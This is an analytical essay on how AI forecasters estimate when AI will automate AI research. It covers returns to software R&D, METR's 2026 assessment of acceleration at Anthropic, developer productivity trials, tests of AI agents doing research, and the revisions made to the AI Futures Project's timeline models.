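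When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and at 1.2 the formula implies an infinite number of doublings within 55 months. Physical limits would prevent this, as they would with Bostrom's equation. When *r* is below 1, progress slows but does not stop, and it can still be fast early on. At 0.8, the first three doublings take 22 months and make performance eight times higher. A value below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth, but progress could still come in a burst large enough to matter to a government.

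### Published estimates of *r*

Researchers infer *r* from history. When software performance and research input both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of input. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, start from an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, which means software performance triples. They take staff and experimental computing to each grow about threefold a year. That gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3, so *r* is about 1, which is the dividing line.

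Neither growth rate is well known. One estimate puts the gain in efficiency at 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, and another puts it at tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research input is still growing threefold a year, *r* is about 0.8 using the first estimate and about 2.1 using the second. The growth in input is uncertain too, because outsiders don't know how much companies spend on running AI to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means that total input is growing faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower than the calculation suggests.

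Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought is more inclined to think that *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. A paper that builds on theirs, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that software progress would then keep accelerating, at least at first. It also estimates that automating the research would initially raise the pace of progress to between 2 and 32 times that of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little confidence.

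Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers statistical techniques for estimating *r* in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, but these can't make up for poor records of what went into the research and what came out. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that range from below 1 to above 1. The estimates also depend heavily on how efficiency is measured. For image recognition, Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, which held the level of capability fixed, found that it doubled every sixteen months. Using OpenAI's figure instead of Epoch AI's lowers *r* from 3 to 1.7.

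All this concerns a future in which AI does the whole job. While people still do much of the research, doubling software performance less than doubles research effort, so *r* has to be higher for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three terms:

*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

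Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. If *r* is 1, a one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, about 60% of the required gain, and it reports that the figure has been rising.

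This conclusion depends on the value of *r*. If *r* is 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of efficiency gains implies, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% exceeds it. A forecaster could reach either conclusion from published numbers without making an arithmetic error.

### Whether computing for experiments sets the pace

The table of doublings assumes that labour is the only thing research needs. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips of a thousand human researchers, they would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

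How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. When labour and experiments count equally and the number of chips stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and less than twofold if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research effort, and progress would then slow down whatever the value of *r*.

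People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose more informative ones, catch mistakes before a run starts and learn more from small models. But some evidence suggests that new methods bring larger gains in big models than in small ones, so a laboratory that saves computing power by testing on small models might miss the most important ideas.

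In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of researchers and chips. The later paper by Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and others calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that a company could learn more by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing. Because that would be expensive, the company could first ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

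The supply of chips has been growing more than threefold a year, and better AI brings in revenue and investment to pay for more chips. A shortage of experiments is therefore a stronger objection to an explosion driven by software alone than to several years of unusually fast progress.

A speed-up could also end for other reasons. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at, and the remaining parts then limit further progress. They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not much better at other work in the economy. That would satisfy their formula but still fall short of superintelligence.

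### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to test these ideas on public data. Then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let in researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers their investigation from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers interviewed about fifteen members of staff and studied internal data on test scores, training computing, headcount and the use of AI. They saw the scores of unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

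METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This overall judgement draws partly on evidence that METR could not publish. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

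The estimate depends on which models it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure at the release of Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
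| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, across alternative choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI, and stressed how uncertain that figure was. People were still running the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

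METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It had low confidence in this view because its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. The finding is evidence against the strongest version of the compute objection, at least for the near future. It does not show whether a laboratory with a hundred times the research labour would run short of experiments, since no such laboratory exists.

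These results went against what many people close to the subject had expected. METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence of past progress on growing computing power. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. People are more persuasive when they change their minds against their own predictions. But the conclusion is the view of most of METR's team, and some members still disagreed.

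### What METR had to judge

Acceleration here is the ratio of the recent pace of progress to the earlier pace, so it depends on both. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a third higher than the measured one, the same recent progress would be 1.4 times the normal pace, the same as the figure for all developers' models, instead of 1.9. METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower than Anthropic's: Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. Only the first would make the acceleration partly an illusion.

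The index also consists of tasks with checkable answers. A one-point gain may not mean the same increase in useful work at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and the latest models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the tests. Passing a test can overstate usefulness. METR's *Notes* include its March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

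It is even harder to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, but nobody could observe that pace because Anthropic did use AI. Ruling out faster growth in training compute leaves other possible causes, such as more staff, better data or a few good ideas, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The 1.9 covers the whole year from October 2025, while the 80% describes the situation at the end of that year, so multiplying them would combine figures for different periods.

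A doubling in the speed of research is also not enough to estimate *r*. Good tools could double the speed once without leading to further gains. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research again, and a single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a one-time gain from the first of many.

Some of the evidence that could help test the assumption was in a report of about a hundred pages that METR submitted to Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. An outsider would need exactly this information to estimate *r* and settle the dispute over experiments. METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than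 would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations anyway.

According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he says the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

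The argument is reasonable, since a recipe for faster AI research would pose the danger the report describes. But it is a weaker reason not to show the evidence in confidence to a second team of evaluators or a government, who could check METR's work without informing competitors. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care what the evidence revealed, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Its conclusions are the best public evidence on the question, but for now they are closer to expert testimony than to a result that others can reproduce. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR used the same access to judge that the company's July models had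 plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Polls, lines of code and a randomised trial

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the estimate from a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

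Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier self-reported fourfold gain. For that figure to be right, the company would have to be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, wording and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on in its February 2026 risk report, and cited its own research on how poorly people answer such surveys.

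Counting output avoids the problem of self-assessment but can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all translate this increase into a more than twofold gain in a researcher's total output. Colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

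METR distrusts self-reports because of an experiment it ran in 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result applied to the models of early 2025 and has not lasted. METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones paid $50 an hour (METR, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models probably do speed developers up, but that the trial's method no longer works. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to help a lot and did not want to risk working without it. The trial therefore lost many of the cases where AI helps most, and probably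 underestimated the gain. Other developers now run several AI agents at once, so the hours spent on one task are no longer a good measure of how much AI speeds them up.

The history of this trial should make both sceptics and enthusiasts cautious, because the slowdown was measured with models that are now obsolete, and the claimed twelvefold gain rests on people's own impressions, which the trial showed to be unreliable. Randomisation is the usual remedy for bias in such impressions, but it gets harder to carry out as people become less willing to work without AI.

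### Can an AI agent do a research project?

Replacing researchers is harder than speeding them up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), part of a project called CRUX, tested directly whether AI can replace them. The team found two good papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The team gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing for experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

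They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But their judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

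AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, yet the agents added caveats instead of reconsidering the design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of the failures.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had answered the same questions themselves by other methods. The papers were bad enough that any resulting bias probably didn't change the verdict, but papers of borderline quality would need independent reviewers. Stronger models have come out since the study. The results also don't show how much of the work at a leading laboratory is open-ended research of this kind, and how much is improving a known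 metric, which AI already does well.

The CRUX result is compatible with METR's. An agent that can do the engineering but can't recognise a promising research question would be very useful to a researcher who can, which matches what Anthropic's staff told METR. It would not yet meet the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher. That gap might close quickly if AI is better at recognising good research than at producing it, because developers could then use AI reviews to train the agents. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because their AI reviewers saw only bad papers and might not have recognised a good one.

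### How much has been quantified

Researchers can now roughly estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research today, at least at one company and for tasks that a computer can check. Critics who say that nobody can put numbers on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development are therefore partly wrong. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and some ways of analysing the data reduce the acceleration almost to nothing, but economists and officials routinely work with estimates that are no better.

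The critics are still right that we don't know whether the speed-up will reinforce itself. Published values of *r* lie on both sides of 1, and moving from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for ten doublings from more than twelve years to just over three. A forecast that depends on *r* is uncertain across that whole range, even if the forecaster reports a single date. Nobody can measure in advance what will happen to *r* after AI takes over the research, because the existing data come from research done by people.

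Much of what remains unknown about the present is information that AI companies have not disclosed. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research budgets divide between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could measure all of these, and the economists think publishing them is feasible.

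## How timeline models turn assumptions into dates

A timeline model tracks a quantity, such as computing power or the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, and estimates how fast it is growing. The modeller then decides what level of that quantity would bring about the predicted event, and works out when the trend will reach it. The modeller can get the growth rate from records but has to argue for the level, because the event has never happened.

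### Brains, evolution and computing power

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted a report forecasting when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra estimated how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford that much.

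Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation had gone into producing one. A low count covers what one brain does between birth and the age of 32, while a high count includes everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. For the high count, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the processing power of a nematode worm. For the other estimates, Cotra started from the brain's processing speed and estimated how much training a model that fast would need.

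| Anchor | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The neural network anchors differ in how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. That amount ranges from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty.

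The lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a factor of ten trillion. Cotra projected that from 2025 the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, algorithms would double in efficiency every two or three years, and spending on a training run would double every two years. Together, these trends would make ten times as much training affordable about every two and a half years, so the choice between the lowest and highest anchors moves the forecast by more than thirty years, even before accounting for the limits Cotra placed on each trend. The weighted mixture of anchors gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050, and Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

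The dates also depend on the assumed trends. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found Cotra close on spending and the price of computing but far off on algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had assumed it grew by 30% a year, relying mainly on one study of a single image-recognition task, but it had grown by 200%. With efficiency tripling every year, the gap between the extreme anchors shrinks from about 33 years to 17.

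Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits on the date, as he wrote in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* on Cold Takes. That is a fair defence of the report, but people who quoted "2050" were using it to pinpoint a date.

Tom Davidson later built a model that kept the brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI automating AI research. It at first predicted AGI in 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

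### The time horizon

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate AI's performance on tasks instead of what it might need. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

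A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's odds of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized the many readers who took this as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. The tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR had rated the longer ones for messiness on a 16-point scale, and they averaged 3.2, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

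One of the main researchers behind the measure lists other omissions in a note published by METR (2026). Horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Some work is worth handing over only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated, because a more capable AI tends to make mistakes that take people longer to fix. Projects that last months usually involve colleagues, but METR's tasks are done alone, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who has a manager or one who works unsupervised.

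METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. When it revised the measure in January 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In March 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

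### Four dates from one measurement

Suppose a forecaster starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. The forecaster could set the target at 167 hours (a working month) or 6,000 hours (about three working years), and could use a doubling time of 212 days (the seven months of METR's original trend) or 105 days (close to the 2024–2025 pace in the same data). Reaching the target takes log₂(target ÷ 16) doublings.

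| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every 212 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 6,000 hours | 8.6 | August 2028 | March 2031 |

The dates range from one to five years after the starting point. The doubling time is measured, but the forecaster still has to choose which years to measure. METR found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Revising the set of tasks and rerunning the tests cut the figure since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

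The target horizon is a choice, since no experiment has shown that an AI can replace a company's programmers once its horizon reaches one month, or three years. At the slower pace, choosing three years instead of one month delays the date by three years. The starting horizon is also uncertain. Starting from 8.5 hours would delay both of the slower dates by about six months, and starting from 55 hours would bring them forward by a year. Testing on longer tasks and collecting more human timings would reduce the uncertainty in the measured inputs, but would not determine where to set the target.

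### Inside the AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation leaves out any change in how fast companies add chips and staff, and any help AI gives to its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes both and works in three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster picks the time horizon such an AI would have. The model converts that horizon into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and projects when a company will have that much. The model allows each doubling of the horizon to require less progress than the last, on the reasoning that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite.

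The model also includes a feedback loop in which automation speeds up AI progress. AI that writes code helps a company run experiments sooner, which leads to better algorithms and then to AI that can do more of the coding. Diminishing returns and a limited supply of chips for experiments weaken this loop.

The second stage adds research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches the later milestones. These include Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, and superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. With Lifland's median parameters, improvements in taste alone would not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer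 than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, though, the doublings got faster.

The forecasters run the model many times with parameters drawn from ranges they consider plausible, which turns their uncertainty into a distribution of dates. Data support some of these ranges, and the group calls the others "intuitive guesses". The forecasters have to judge what horizon an Automated Coder needs and how much easier each doubling becomes. According to METR's note, the second judgement can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a plain exponential in December 2025 and changed nothing else, the date slipped five years, to 2034.

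Forecasters also adjust their models' results before publishing them. That December, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to find out how much of this complexity matters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the larger model, and leaves out the time horizon. If AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their labour by 1/(1 − *f*). Kwa estimated that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which multiplies labour by 1.33 to 2. At 99% the factor is 100, and the model's median date for reaching 99% is 2032.

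Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions in the model, including that AI never automates all the work and that its horizon grows no faster than exponentially. The result suggests that AI could do nearly all AI research by the mid-2030s even without the most disputed parameter. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model, took many of its values from educated guesses in other forecasts, and thinks it probably can't be tested on earlier data because AI automated so little before 2025.

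### titotal's critique of the first version

The December 2025 model replaced one that the group had published with "AI 2027" that April. In June, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the code of the earlier model line by line. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the curve that the forecasters gave about a 40% chance of being right. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the time needed for an unlimited number of doublings was

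4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, so it reaches every possible target before then. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation still gave a median of 2035 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder.

titotal then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, while one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3–30%. The group's preferred method was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In fact, the code ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those dates.

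Lastly, titotal drew six curves that could each be said to fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The curves put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never. Most put it within ten years, but titotal noted that most of the curves relied on the assumptions that current trends would continue, that superhuman coding was possible soon, and that time horizons were a reasonable measure of progress.

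Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model, and dropped an argument for the accelerating curve that in fact counted against it. But they disagreed that a model should leave out a factor because nobody has data on it. They argued that moving from hundred-year tasks to thousand-year ones should be easier than moving from one-day tasks to ten-day ones, which a plain exponential ignores. They also defended overriding the RE-Bench fit, because it levelled off at 0.5 when people had already written solutions that scored 1.0. They called the model the least bad one available, and an updated version still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

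In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi welcomed the scrutiny but thought titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. Every forecast does assume something about what lies beyond the data, even one that extends a straight line. But a guess with no data behind it needs a wide range, and the original model fixed the 10% figure exactly. Being the least bad model also doesn't make it good enough to plan by. titotal advised looking for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about how AI develops.

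### Nineteen months of revisions

The group has published its reasons each time it changed its dates. The table's first row gives medians for a superhuman coder, the next three for an Automated Coder, and the last for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the hardest of the three to reach.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | First model |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model with weaker feedback from automation |
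| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster doubling times; Kokotajlo lowered the target |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new ways of setting the target |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, from April 2025, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

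With Lifland's median parameters and the accelerating curve, the December revision moved the date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had overlooked diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated AI's early contribution. Slower growth in chips and staff, the computing needed for experiments, and new parameter estimates each added about a year. AI Futures Project acknowledged that these modelling changes had shifted its views more than the evidence of the previous eight months had.

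By April 2026, new models had kept up the fast trend of the previous two years, and METR had revised its measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

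Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to avoid having to choose a horizon. Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

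The target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but current uplift is hard to measure. METR's second trial of developers suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while the average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff was 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if uplift in August 2026 was 1.2, and September 2027 if it was 4.

The group's other new method related AI companies' revenue to the capability of their models and guessed how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. The distributions were still wide, with Lifland's middle 80% running from June 2027 to October 2070 and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. The group also made clear for the first time that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a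 government should read them as forecasts of what happens if nobody intervenes.

Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts again because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled. If AI accounts for 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, it sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Dividing 2 by 1.2, the relative pace that would remain without AI, gives nearly the same answer. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the group's most aggressive, had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November 2026.

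The 1.7 figure is much less certain than it looks. If AI's share is still assumed to be 80%, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies an AI contribution of about 1.2, and its high figure of 3 implies about 2.4.

### What agreement between the methods is worth

Lifland and colleagues used several methods in November to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
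| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only explosion | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold contribution | February 2027 |

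The last method keeps only those of the model's existing simulations in which AI's contribution is about 1.7 in November 2026. Their median date for the milestone is February 2027. This is sooner than the simple extrapolations suggest because AI already has better research taste in most of these simulations, and because they include further automation. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a contribution of 1.2 in May 2026, which implies slower growth than in most of the others.

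This would be the right way to learn from the new figure if only the model's parameters were in doubt, and not its structure. But an observation that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4 in 100 simulated histories had a contribution as high as 1.7, so the February date would rest on a small and unusual group of them. The modelers looked for the cause of the error but could not reach a strong conclusion. Until someone finds it, February 2027 deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations, which at least don't depend on the part that failed.

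The dates in the table are close together, but they are far from independent. Most of the methods rely on information about Anthropic, including METR's assessment and the company's own surveys and data. Most also extend a recent trend, so their dates would all be too early if the past year's progress was a temporary burst. One small group chose what would count as a Superhuman AI Researcher on each scale.

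Averaging several methods reduces error much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose five methods each have a typical error of two years. If the errors are independent, the average of the five has a typical error of 0.9 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 1.8 years, hardly better than using one method. The correlated methods would also tend to produce dates that are close together, which a reader could easily mistake for confirmation.

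In August, Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project was struck that three methods had independently given basically the same answer, and he became slightly more confident as a result. By November, all the authors had changed their forecasts substantially. The group had conceded that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing parameters, although they tried not to look at the results first. The similar dates might therefore reflect those views more than evidence about AI.

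### Responsiveness or fragility

A forecaster who learns something surprising should change the forecast. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions, explained why, and published enough detail for outsiders to find its mistakes. Its forecasts also covered a wide range of dates around each median. Lifland's August forecast already gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, so an early date was within his range. On this reading, such swings are normal for honest forecasting when good data have only just begun to appear.

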